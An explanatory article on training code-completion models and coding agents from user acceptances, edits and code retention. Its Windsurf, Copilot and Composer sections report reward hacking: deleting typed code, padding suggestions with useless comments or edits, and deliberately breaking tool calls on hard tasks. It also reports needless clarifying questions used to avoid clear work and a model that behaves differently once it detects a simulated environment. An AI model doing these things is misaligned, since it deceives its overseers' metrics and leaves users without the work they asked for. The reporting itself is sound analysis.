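Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. According to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this means more relevant completions and fewer distractions for developers.

If the number of requests stayed the same, total acceptances rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.011). Cursor hasn't published the old acceptance rate.

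| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
| Accepted | 30 | 30.3 |
| Rejected | 70 | 48.7 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 38.4% |

In this example, users accept about as many suggestions as before and see 30% fewer unwanted ones. If, as in the earlier example, each suggestion takes 3 seconds to check and each acceptance saves 15 seconds of work, the total time saved rises from 150 to about 218 seconds. This benefit is plausible and comes almost entirely from reading fewer suggestions.

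Training also seems to have done more than hide suggestions. A filter that removed 21% of suggestions, all of them unwanted, would have raised the acceptance rate by 26.6%. The reported increase was slightly higher, at 28%, so if requests stayed the same, some suggestions must have become more acceptable. They may have become more accurate, or just shorter.

But requests may have changed. In JetBrains' test of a trigger model, de Moor and colleagues found that blocking some completions changed how people used the rest. Tab could have a similar effect because a user who sees fewer suggestions may type more, and each typed character triggers another request.

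Cursor's result is good evidence that online training can change a widely used product in the direction the reward specifies, but much weaker evidence that developers got more done. The acceptance rate is closely related to the reward, so it can't be used as an independent check on whether the reward was a good one. Cursor didn't report the size of accepted suggestions, how much of the code developers kept, or whether it was correct. It also gave no group sizes or margins of error, and didn't say whether it compared the models in an A/B test.

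A later Copilot experiment shows that acceptance counts can miss a drop in how much code users keep. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Gong, Liggett and colleagues at Microsoft tested a single model for completions and next-edit suggestions against the two models it was meant to replace. Accepted suggestions per user rose by 2.9%, which wasn't statistically significant, but the number of accepted characters that users kept for at least 30 seconds fell by 13.3%, which was. After Microsoft also changed how the editor displayed suggestions, the fall was 3.3% and no longer significant.

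### More code per suggestion in Windsurf

Cognition took a different approach with the Tab model in Windsurf, its code editor. *Windsurf Tab v2* (February 2026) argues that an acceptance rate is too high if the assistant achieves it by making suggestions only about once an hour. Cognition therefore held the acceptance rate and the frequency of predictions roughly constant and tried to make each prediction longer.

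The new model produced 54% more characters per prediction on average. If it made predictions as often as before and users accepted the same share of them, users probably received considerably more code from the assistant. The increase depends on which predictions grew, because users might accept the short ones and reject the long ones. Cognition reports 25% to 75% more accepted code, depending on the user's settings.

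Cursor's users saw fewer suggestions but accepted about as many as before, while Windsurf's users got more code from each suggestion. Windsurf's measure, like Codeium's characters per opportunity, can reward needlessly long code. Cognition's announcement gives no figures for code retention or correctness.

Reinforcement learning was only part of the change. Cognition had also found that Tab was using instructions copied from Windsurf's coding agent, including descriptions of tools that Tab couldn't use. Shortening these instructions by 76% made the model faster and better. Other fixes gave it a clearer description of the cursor's position and more code from related files.

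The early attempts at reinforcement learning went wrong. In one example, a user types `def` to begin a Python function, and the model apparently proposes deleting the word, because a file with an unfinished function won't run. Keeping the file runnable is a reasonable aim for a coding agent that has finished its work, but it makes no sense while a developer is still typing. Cognition calls this a reward hack, meaning that the model earned the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Cognition repeatedly revised the reward and wrote new tests to catch such behaviour.

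Cognition used A/B tests on its users to evaluate the new model, but doesn't say that it used live acceptances as the training reward. The `def` example suggests that at least one early reward depended on whether the code would run. A reward based on acceptances would probably have discouraged the model from deleting `def`, since few people who have just typed it want it removed.

In interviews, some users called the model too aggressive and others said it wasn't bold enough. Cognition responded by letting users choose the level of "aggression". In terms of Cursor's threshold, a user who hates interruptions might want *t* to be 50%, while another would be happy with 10%. Training one model on everyone's reactions produces a compromise that may suit neither of them.

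GitHub Copilot introduced a similar setting in October 2026. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) explains that users can choose low, medium or high eagerness, which changes how often suggestions appear and how large they are. To train the first version, the team collected good responses to the same prompt from several variants of the model and sorted them by how many characters they changed. The model learned to give smaller responses when the prompt contained a low-eagerness tag and larger ones when it contained a high-eagerness tag. In the team's demonstration, the low setting builds a Python class through five small suggestions, while the high setting uses three larger ones that also add error checks. Because the model learned the settings from these examples, users can make it less eager without first rejecting dozens of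 suggestions.

### The cost of reading and the value of waiting

Cursor hasn't published how its reward accounts for size or later suggestions, but Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, give a complete formula for a related problem. They studied ordinary text, such as messages, and treated autocomplete as a sequence of decisions. After each typed character, the system either shows one of several candidate words or waits. If the user accepts a suggestion of length *n* characters, the reward is

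(1 − *α*)*n* − *β*

If the user ignores a suggestion of *n* characters, the reward is −*αn* − *β*, where *α* is the time spent reading each character and *β* is the time spent looking towards the suggestion and back. The user spends this time whether or not they accept the suggestion. Waiting earns a reward of 0. Rewards are measured in units of the time it takes to write one character.

With a probability *p* of acceptance, the expected reward is *pn* − *αn* − *β*, so a suggestion is worth showing if

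*p* > *α* + *β*/*n*

Chitnis and colleagues initially set *α* to 40/521 and *β* to 60/521, because they estimated that it takes 40 milliseconds to read a character, 60 to move the eyes and 521 to write a character. The writing estimate was high because it came from a device that detects handwriting from muscle signals. With these values, a one-character suggestion needs a 19% chance of acceptance, but a ten-character suggestion needs only 9%. Unlike Cursor's simplified reward, this one lowers the threshold for longer suggestions.

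That calculation treats each suggestion separately, but waiting is sometimes better. Suppose the user has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". The system can guess now or wait for the next letter, which will identify the word. Assume a high penalty for reading, with *α* at 0.4 and *β* unchanged. Guessing now has an expected immediate reward of 0.085, so a system that considers only the immediate reward will guess. If it guesses wrong, it can still suggest the right word one letter later, which brings the expected total to 0.33. Waiting and then suggesting the right word earns more, 0.48.

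With the original, lower penalty for reading, guessing immediately is better even when the system looks ahead. The researchers also compared the two kinds of policy on 500 common words. The policies disagreed in only about 2% of situations, even at the penalties where looking ahead mattered most.

They then trained several reinforcement learning systems on simulated users who accepted every correct suggestion. The best system had an average total reward of 9.37, compared with 9.27 for a rule that showed a word whenever the language model's probability for it met a fixed threshold. The difference was within the margin of error. A system trained with PPO saved the most typing but made so many wrong suggestions that its total reward was lower.

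To measure how much reading a suggestion actually delays typing, the researchers asked nine people to type 42 sentences with and without suggestions. A suggestion that matched what the person wanted to type delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds, and one that didn't match delayed it by about 50. Longer suggestions caused no greater delay. Because the delays were so short, the best fixed rule for speed was to show a suggestion every time.

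Chitnis and colleagues don't recommend doing that, because earlier research had found that people dislike constant suggestions and often like autocomplete even when it slows them down. The paper concludes that future systems should aim for satisfaction and convenience as well as speed, which is an argument for learning from users' choices. Its time measurements don't transfer well to programming, though. A glance is enough to check the end of a familiar word, while programmers in the earlier Copilot studies took seconds to check code. Because code takes so much longer to check, looking ahead may matter more than it did in these experiments.

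### An open recipe and the problem of finding users

RLinf, an open-source reinforcement learning project, has published software for building a small version of Cursor's system. According to RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*, the user installs a modified version of Continue, an open-source coding assistant for VS Code. The assistant requests completions from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code model, and sends the user's reactions to a training service that updates the model.

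RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) labels a completion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule can count slow reading as rejection, which could put long suggestions at a disadvantage. In Copilot Arena, where people compared two completions, the median choice took seven seconds, so ten seconds isn't especially long.

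RLinf uses PPO because each request normally produces one suggestion and one reaction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative, needs several answers to the same prompt so it can reward those that are better than the group's average, but a developer at work won't review several versions of the same line.

RLinf didn't have enough real users to test the system properly, so it used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score completions from 0 to 10. It used 3,000 Python examples for training and 1,000 for testing. Training raised the small model's average test score from 4.5 to 6.9. A model from the same family with about 20 times as many weights scored 6.5. But the same kind of judge scored completions in both training and testing, so the small model may partly have learned that judge's preferences. The experiment provides no evidence about how real developers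 would react.

Microsoft also uses a language model to judge the output of Copilot's newest suggestion model, even though Copilot has plenty of users. In the first phase of training, the suggestion model writes eight responses to each recorded editing situation. A grader that combines fixed rules with a language model gives each response a 1 or a 0, and a policy gradient update makes the successful responses more probable. The data are on-policy because the current model writes the responses, and Microsoft can collect them without releasing each checkpoint to users.

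Users' reactions affected the reward only indirectly, through the grader. Gong and colleagues compared the grader's verdicts with users' decisions to accept or reject earlier suggestions, and had a coding agent revise the grader's instructions over 24 rounds. Acceptance was later one of the measures in A/B tests.

A grader lets Microsoft reject a suggestion for faults that a user might miss, such as code that no longer compiles, but it doesn't prevent reward hacking. When the team tried a bonus for responses containing several edits, some models learned to add meaningless ones, such as trivial comments. The team dropped the bonus and let the language model judge whether extra edits were useful.

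## Training on edits and on code that is kept

An edit shows what the developer wanted instead of the suggestion, while an acceptance or rejection shows at most whether they wanted it. Suppose the assistant suggests `return sum(i.price for i in items) / len(items)`, which crashes when the basket is empty. The developer accepts it and then adds ` if items else 0` at the end. The acceptance log counts this as a success, but the edited file contains a correct line that the model could have suggested, and comparing the two lines reveals the mistake.

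### One snapshot as a training pair

Copilot's plugin was already collecting this kind of evidence in 2022 by taking snapshots thirty seconds after each acceptance or rejection. For the shop function, a snapshot would give this request and answer.

| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | the code around the cursor, with `def average_price(items):` just before it |
| Answer | `return sum(i.price for i in items) / len(items) if items else 0` |

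Training on this pair makes a model more likely to give that answer to that request. The pair is useful partly because a completion is usually a fragment that can't run on its own. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026 survey, explains that researchers therefore rarely rely on running completions to reward them, and often compare them with reference code instead. The code a developer ends up with can serve as that reference.

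Snapshots add the most information after a rejection, when the log otherwise contains nothing about what the developer wanted. But if the developer types `if not items:` and stops to think, a snapshot taken after thirty seconds may contain only half a function, and a model trained on it learns to leave functions unfinished.

The programmer who found these snapshots only inferred that GitHub trained on them, so it may never have done so. The plugin also recorded which repository the code belonged to, so the programmer thought GitHub might be able to clean up the noisy pairs later. Snippets never left the machines of users who had opted out of product improvement.

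### Three ways to learn from an edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that one edit provides three kinds of training data. Let *x* be the context, *y* the model's response and *y*′ the user's edited version.

- The model can imitate the edit. Training then raises the average of log *π*(*y*′ | *x*), the log probability of the edited version.
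- The model can learn a preference, with *y*′ as the better response and *y* as the worse one.
- The edit distance between *y* and *y*′ can serve as a cost, which reinforcement learning tries to lower. In the shop example, the developer added 16 characters to a 47-character line, so the cost is 0.34.

For the preference method, Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the average of

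log *σ*(*β* log [*π*(*y*′ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*′ | *x*)] − *β* log [*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)])

Here *π* is the model in training, *π*₀ is the model before training, *β* sets how much a change in probability counts, and *σ* is the S-shaped function that Copilot's filter used. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the value of *σ* is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the corrected line and halves that of the crashing line, then with *β* = 1 the value in the outer brackets is log 4, and the value of *σ* rises to 0.8.

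This method has an advantage over a simple reward for acceptance, which makes the whole crashing line more probable. The two lines share their first 47 characters, so the probabilities of that part cancel, leaving only the model's choice after `len(items)` to stop or add the check for an empty basket. If the two versions differ from the first word onward, nothing cancels and the advantage disappears.

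Imitation works well only if the edited version is good. Misra and colleagues prove a limit that depends on *γ*, the lowest probability that a user turns a response straight into the ideal one. If *γ* is 0.3, up to 70% of the distance between the model's responses and the ideal ones can remain after editing. Collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't remove the resulting error, because the model copies partly corrected answers. The preference method avoids this problem because the edit only has to improve the response, but its data must cover the kinds of response a better model would give.

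The proofs for both methods assume that users are more likely to change a worse response into a better one than the reverse. But programmers often edit for other reasons. The developer who renamed `price` to `unit_price` had changed their mind about the name, and the original suggestion was fine when Copilot made it. Unedited lines can also mislead, because imitation trains the model to reproduce bugs that nobody noticed.

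Misra and colleagues tested the methods on summaries and emails, using language models to simulate users. Each user had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a friendly tone. "Strong" users edited the text to meet all their preferences, while "weak" users edited it to meet only some at a time. The table gives the average edit distance per response after training, relative to the response's length, so lower is better. The final test always used strong users.

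| Training method | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preference together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitation helped a lot when users had corrected everything and hardly at all when they had corrected only part, as the theory predicts. No method was best in every case, and preference training once did worse than no training. The researchers didn't test the cost method because it was difficult to implement. The experiment didn't involve coding, but developers who change just enough to get their code running probably resemble the weak users, which would weaken the case for plain imitation.

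An earlier paper, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), used edits without changing the model's weights. A language model described why a user had made an edit, and the system stored the description and added it to the prompt for similar requests. If a developer kept adding checks for empty lists, the description might be "handles empty input". In tests, again with simulated users editing summaries and emails, this approach needed less editing than the alternatives. Users can read and correct the description, and one person's habits don't change the model for everyone else.

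### Augment's editing records

Augment, which makes a coding assistant, has trained its completion model on developers' editing behaviour. Dong (2024), in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, explains that a paid rater might need a whole day to understand a large codebase well enough to label one example. Asking developers to choose between two suggestions would interrupt their work. Augment's alternative has three steps:

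1. The system saves the contents of the repository and the state of the editor at regular intervals, and records each change to the text. Augment can then reconstruct the code as it stood at any moment.
2. Augment uses these records to train a reward model, which gives completions a score. Because the reward model doesn't need ranked pairs of answers, it can learn from 100 times as much data.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the completion model to raise its scores.

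The records came from Augment's own development work and from open-source projects whose developers had opted in. The company excluded customers' code.

Dong reports that this improved accuracy on an internal benchmark as much as doubling the model's size. The post also compares the gain to having ten times as much fine-tuning data, although its chart caption says twice as much. A later post, *Context beats modeling* (Shen and Agrawal, 2025), lists how much this and other improvements to the completion model each added on an internal benchmark.

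| Improvement | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|
| Better data selection | 0.2% |
| Better division of code into chunks for retrieval | 0.4% |
| Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors | 1.3% |
| Better base model | 1.5% |
| Recent edits as input | 2.6% |

The two claims could both be true, since doubling the model's size might also have added only about 1.3%. But "as much as doubling the model size" sounds like a much bigger improvement than 1.3%.

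In Augment's comparison, the largest gain came from showing the model what the developer had just changed, which helped twice as much as the reinforcement learning did. In one of Augment's examples, a developer replaces several of a function's parameters with a single `filter_config`, while older calls to the function still use the previous form. The current file alone doesn't show which form to follow, but the recent edits do. This method uses edits as information about the task rather than as a judgement on earlier suggestions.

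Neither post explains how Augment turns text changes into a score, or whether deleting an accepted suggestion lowers it. Augment also doesn't give the details of its reinforcement learning algorithm, the size of the model or the number of developers. Dong reports that the algorithm reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 8% compared with conventional methods. That suggests the aim was close to predicting what developers would type. Augment gives no separate figures for the effect of this training on acceptance, code retention or correctness in real use.

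### GitHub's change of metric

GitHub initially focused on the acceptance rate, but this could favour short suggestions, so the company also began to aim for more accepted and retained characters. In October 2025, GitHub reported that a new completion model had raised the number of these characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If both figures are per suggestion shown, the average accepted suggestion left about 7% more text in the file (1.20 / 1.12 ≈ 1.07).

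GitHub lists retained characters among the measures in its A/B tests, so it uses them in release testing. Its reinforcement learning instead rewarded the model for quality (code that compiles and follows the project's style), relevance to the surrounding file, and helpfulness, which included saving manual work and using up-to-date libraries. GitHub doesn't explain how it calculated these rewards. In its offline tests, a language model scores completions on the same three criteria.

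Under an early version of the training, the model favoured long completions and added too many comments, which GitHub calls reward hacking. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments. Counting retained characters might not have exposed the problem. If Copilot puts `# Add up the prices of all items` above the 40-character `return sum(item.price for item in items)` and the developer leaves the comment there, the retained count rises from 40 to 72, although the comment only restates the code.

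A failed release test can lead developers to change what the reward measures. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that Microsoft counts the accepted characters each user keeps for 30 seconds and for five minutes, and won't release a model that causes a statistically significant fall in either count. When the team removed Copilot's separate completion model and used the next-edit model for completions too, accepted suggestions fell by 22% and characters kept for 30 seconds fell by 19%.

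The team suspected that developers were accepting suggestions that started well, then rewriting them because they were incomplete. It had a language model expand 908 short suggestions into complete ones for training. It also added another grader that gives no reward for incomplete code, such as a test without its assertion. The average edit in the team's offline test then grew from 38 to 59 inserted characters.

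Five of the ten models trained this way still significantly reduced the number of characters users kept for five minutes. Microsoft's offline tests also predicted retention poorly. Real users tended to dismiss fewer suggestions from models with a better ratio of simulated acceptances to rejections, but they didn't tend to keep more characters. With only eight to ten experiments in each phase of the project, neither pattern was statistically significant.

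### Teaching a model the next edit

A model that makes next-edit suggestions has to predict the edit itself. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on internal pull requests, since these contain both old and new versions of the code. The resulting model performed worse than an ordinary language model. It tended not to edit unfinished code or the line the developer was typing, and it often suggested no edit at all.

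A pull request contains the finished change but not the order of the edits or the attempts that the developer abandoned. In the shop example, it would show `price` replaced by `unit_price` in several places, but not that the developer changed the definition first, which is when suggesting the other changes becomes useful. Pull requests also contain almost no examples of moments when the assistant should suggest nothing.

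GitHub recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company. A small set of carefully chosen edits produced better models than a larger, less selective set. The first successful model learned by imitating these edits.

The model couldn't learn from imitation which edits are bad, and every training example needed a known next edit. GitHub then added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading the suggestions. The grading model checks whether a suggestion is correct and whether the change is easy to read on the screen, and the team keeps adding criteria as it finds new kinds of unhelpful edit. The grading model can assess suggestions even when nobody recorded what the developer did next.

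Microsoft later also used recorded edits to train the model to propose several related changes at once. The model normally takes a history of recent edits and predicts the next one. Microsoft moved the latest edits out of that history and into the answer, so the model had to predict them too. A language model checked that each edit had the same purpose or followed logically. The team had also tried choosing training examples with fixed rules alone, but the rules let through weak edits and excluded useful ones.

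At first, next-edit suggestions covered only a small area around the cursor. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes how Copilot extended them to the whole file.

GitHub compared each of its three releases in 2025 with the model in use at the time. The last two columns below are calculated by multiplying GitHub's figures, assuming that these figures are relative changes and that the hide rate is the share of shown suggestions that developers hid.

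| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Acceptances per opportunity | Hidden suggestions per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% | −3% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% | −35% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% | −44% |

The November model had the largest rise in acceptance rate, slightly ahead of May's, but total acceptances fell by about 4% (0.755 × 1.265 = 0.955) if the number of opportunities stayed the same. Developers also had to hide far fewer suggestions, so the trade-off was probably worthwhile. Before the May release, developers had complained that Copilot showed too many suggestions, and GitHub had made the model suggest code less often. Only April's release clearly gave developers more suggestions they wanted.

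GitHub tested nearly thirty other models over the summer before it found one good enough to replace the May version. Picking a winner from so many candidates tends to exaggerate its measured gains, because the choice depends partly on luck. GitHub didn't report how much of the accepted code developers kept.

### Code that survives until the merge

Coding agents often commit their work to a project's history, so researchers can check much later what became of it. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic model on records from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The critic reads a record of the agent's work and predicts whether the work succeeded.

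The researchers divided each conversation into segments, which run from a user's request to the point where the agent reports that it has finished. They traced each segment to its commits, and from there to a pull request. A segment's code survival is

lines still present in the final merged change / lines the segment added or modified

Suppose an agent writes 80 lines for the shop's discount codes. The user asks for a simpler version, and the agent replaces 20 of those lines before a colleague merges the pull request. The first segment has a survival of 60/80, or 0.75. If the merge were the label, both segments would count as complete successes, even though the second partly undid the first.

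Only about 4% of the segments (5,349 of 151,837) had a survival label, and about 6% had a merge label. To learn from the segments without these labels too, Wang and colleagues had a language model check every segment for 24 features, including whether the agent had misunderstood the request, whether it had skipped testing, and whether the user had asked it to undo the work. They trained the critic to predict these features as well as the outcome.

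The researchers measured how often a critic rates a successful segment above an unsuccessful one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best survival critic scored 0.69, and the merge critic trained the same way scored 0.58. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45 for survival and 0.48 for merges, so passing benchmark tests did not predict either outcome.

The evidence that survival makes a better label than merging is weaker. Each critic predicted its own kind of outcome, so their scores are hard to compare. Without the 24 features, the scores were almost equal, at 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merging. The survival critic's 0.69 also depended on counting a segment as successful only if all its code survived. Counting a segment as successful if at least half its code survived lowered the score to 0.54.

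Both critics helped choose between attempts at a benchmark task. On tasks where some of the agents' eight attempts passed and others failed, a randomly chosen attempt passed 57.9% of the time. The survival critic's choice passed 73.8% of the time, and the merge critic's 72.1%.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a code model on 3,673 segments whose code had survived in full. The model solved 252 of 500 benchmark tasks, up from 233 before training. Training on the same number of randomly chosen segments gave 231, and training on segments chosen by the critic gave 239. The gain of 19 tasks is promising, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of survival. Most of the random segments had no traceable commit, so the surviving ones may have been better examples because they had led to committed code. A comparison with committed code that later disappeared would have been more informative.

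### What a later signal costs

Waiting longer brings the evidence closer to what the developer wanted from the code, but leaves fewer labels to learn from.

| Signal | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | within seconds | code that the developer accepts only to inspect |
| Edits and retained text | usually within ten minutes | faults that a reviewer finds the next day |
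| Survival until the merge | when the pull request is merged | faults that appear once customers use the program |
| Later bug fixes | weeks or months after the merge | faults that nobody has found |

Suppose an agent completes 100,000 pieces of work and about half succeed. If every piece had a label, the company would know the success rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. With labels for a random 4%, the margin would be about 1.5 points, too wide to detect many of the small differences between successive models. In practice, the labelled 4% aren't random, because work that never reaches a commit has no survival label.

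Collecting more acceptance data doesn't correct a misleading signal, though. In the earlier example, model B had a higher acceptance rate than model A because its mistakes were harder to spot. A larger sample would only make the company more confident in choosing the worse model.

Later outcomes are also harder to trace to a particular suggestion. By the time a pull request is merged, the code may combine output from several conversations with the developer's own changes. A line may have disappeared because it was wrong or because the team dropped the feature. Tracing an outcome to a single-line completion would be harder still.

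The delay matters more for online reinforcement learning than for imitation learning. Online reinforcement learning needs reactions to the current model, and a label that arrives after a month is a reaction to a model that the company has probably replaced. Imitation learning can still use a developer's corrected code, whichever model made the original suggestion.

A critic avoids the delay by predicting the eventual outcome as soon as the agent finishes, and it can also score work that will never get a label. But a code model trained to get high scores from the critic may learn to exploit the critic's mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that relying on the critic's scores alone could lead to reward hacking, and they recommend keeping people involved in checking the results.

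## Reinforcement learning from users' responses to coding agents

A coding agent may change a dozen files before the user sees the result. It often writes the changes straight into the project, so there is no Tab press to log. Cursor instead looks at what happens to the code afterwards and what the user types next.

### What replaces the Tab press

Cursor measures code retention for agents with a metric it calls the "Keep Rate". For each set of changes the agent proposes, Cursor tracks the fraction still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. The rate falls if the user corrects the code by hand or has the agent redo it.

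A language model also judges from the user's reply whether the user was satisfied. Cursor treats a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job, and a pasted stack trace (the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes) as a reliable sign that it didn't.

Suppose the agent has just added discount codes to the shop's checkout. The user might respond in any of these ways.

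| What the user does next | Agent's code | Next message | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "Now add gift cards" | Kept | Satisfied | The code works, or the user hasn't found the bug yet. |
| Pastes a stack trace | Partly replaced later | Dissatisfied | The new code crashed, or it exposed an older bug. |
| Rewrites the discount function by hand | Partly kept | None | The code was wrong, or the user disliked its style. |
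| Writes "Actually, let customers combine two codes" | Partly replaced later | Unclear | The user changed their mind. |
| Closes the project for good | Kept | None | The work was finished, or the user gave up. |

A user who rewrites the function by hand sends no message, so only the Keep Rate reflects the problem. Neither measure distinguishes a finished project from an abandoned one.

Cursor has used measures like these to compare versions of its agent. In November 2025, it reported that semantic search, which finds code by meaning instead of exact wording, had improved code retention and reduced requests showing user dissatisfaction. In March 2026, it described using users' responses as rewards in training.

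### One reward for a long session

A user responds to an agent's whole result, but training has to change the probability of individual steps. Credit assignment means working out which steps made the result better or worse. Suppose the discount session went like this.

| Step | What the agent did | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found the checkout code | Necessary |
| 2 | Called a tool that doesn't exist, and got an error | Wasted a few seconds |
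| 3 | Subtracted the discount from the total | Caused a bug when the discount exceeds the total |
| 4 | Added a clear message for expired codes | Useful |
| 5 | Ran the existing tests, which passed | Useful, but missed the bug |

The user replies that a €20 discount code on a €15 basket gives a total of −€5, and the session gets a reward of −1. A simple policy gradient update then makes all five steps less likely, including the helpful message and the test run. The reply pointed to step 3, but the reward doesn't contain that information.

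Training can still work because useful steps turn up more often in successful sessions, but it needs many sessions. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1, and running the tests raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. The average reward then rises by 0.1, while the rewards of single sessions have a standard deviation of about 1. The difference reaches twice its standard error after about 800 sessions in which the agent runs the tests and 800 in which it doesn't. If a failed tool call lowers the chance of success by only half a percentage point, reaching that threshold takes about 80,000 sessions with the failed call and 80,000 without it.

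Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* is an interview with Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for the model Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others. Cassano compares the reward to a thumbs up or thumbs down at the end of the agent's work and confirms that credit assignment gets harder as sessions get longer.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

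On 26 March 2026, Jackson and colleagues published their account of training Composer on users' responses, which they call real-time reinforcement learning. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
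4. It runs the updated model on automatic tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the new checkpoint to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, compared with 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab. This is fast enough to keep the data fully or nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues note that the rewards are still noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data.

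Cursor uses users' responses as the reward in this training and uses CursorBench to decide whether a checkpoint can be released. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the benchmark's tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of the public benchmark SWE-bench. Its task descriptions are also much shorter than SWE-bench's, with a median of 390 characters, so the agent has to infer more of what the engineer wanted.

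Cursor adds live training to simulation because users are harder to simulate than computers. A computer runs a command in much the same way whether or not the session is real, but a simulated user would have to decide when to object, what to leave unsaid and when to change the request. Any mistakes in those decisions would become part of the training. Live training avoids these mistakes because it uses real people.

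Simulating the computer environment causes problems too. Cassano reports that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is simulated, and then tries tricks that it doesn't use with real users.

Live training can't replace simulation. Nobody will use a bad agent long enough to train it, so the model has to be good before the first cycle starts. Training only on responses to the current checkpoint also leaves Cursor's processors idle much of the time while responses come in.

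Simulation also allows methods like GRPO, which need several attempts at the same task. Dzhulgakov gives 16 or 128 attempts as examples. These methods compare each reward with the average for that task, so the score reflects the task's difficulty. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the average is −0.75. Subtracting it gives each success a score of 1.75 and each failure −0.25. A real user gives the agent one attempt, so a failure on a nearly impossible task can score as low as a failure on an easy one.

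### The results for Composer 1.5

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. They also don't say how long an edit had to last or whether the percentages are relative changes.

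If they are relative changes, the effect on users' satisfaction is small. If 10% of the agent's responses originally led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a fall of 3.13% would bring that to 9.69%, or about one fewer such follow-up in every 320 responses. To distinguish such a small change from chance, Cursor would need about 70,000 responses in each group, and more if many went to the same users. Cursor probably has that many, so the effect may well be real.

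The follow-up result could also be partly due to the shorter wait, since people may complain less when they get an answer sooner. The test can't separate this effect from that of better code. And the two measures of users' responses are close to what Cursor was training the model to improve, as with Tab's acceptance rate. An independent check, such as the number of bugs in the code that users kept, would be more convincing.

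### Broken tool calls

Jackson and colleagues describe two reward hacks in Composer's live training. The simpler one involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not earn a negative reward.

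Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A discarded example has no effect on the update, which amounts to a reward of 0. As training makes honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, the alternatives, including the broken call, become more likely. On a task with a 90% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average, which is more than a broken call would earn.

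Discarding invalid calls probably looked like harmless data cleaning. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, a genuine attempt that earns −0.6 is again the better choice. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

### Questions in place of edits

In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This hack was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often good.

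A hypothetical example shows why this increased the reward. An edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user removes it, while a question earns 0. The last column includes a small penalty for asking.

| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Edit now | Ask a question | Ask, with a penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 45% | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |

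Without the penalty, the model earns the most reward by asking a question whenever its chance of success is below 50%, even if the request was clear but difficult. Tab's reward has the same structure, since showing nothing earns 0. That works for Tab because a developer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, but an agent that answers a clear request for discount codes with a question hasn't done the work the user needs.

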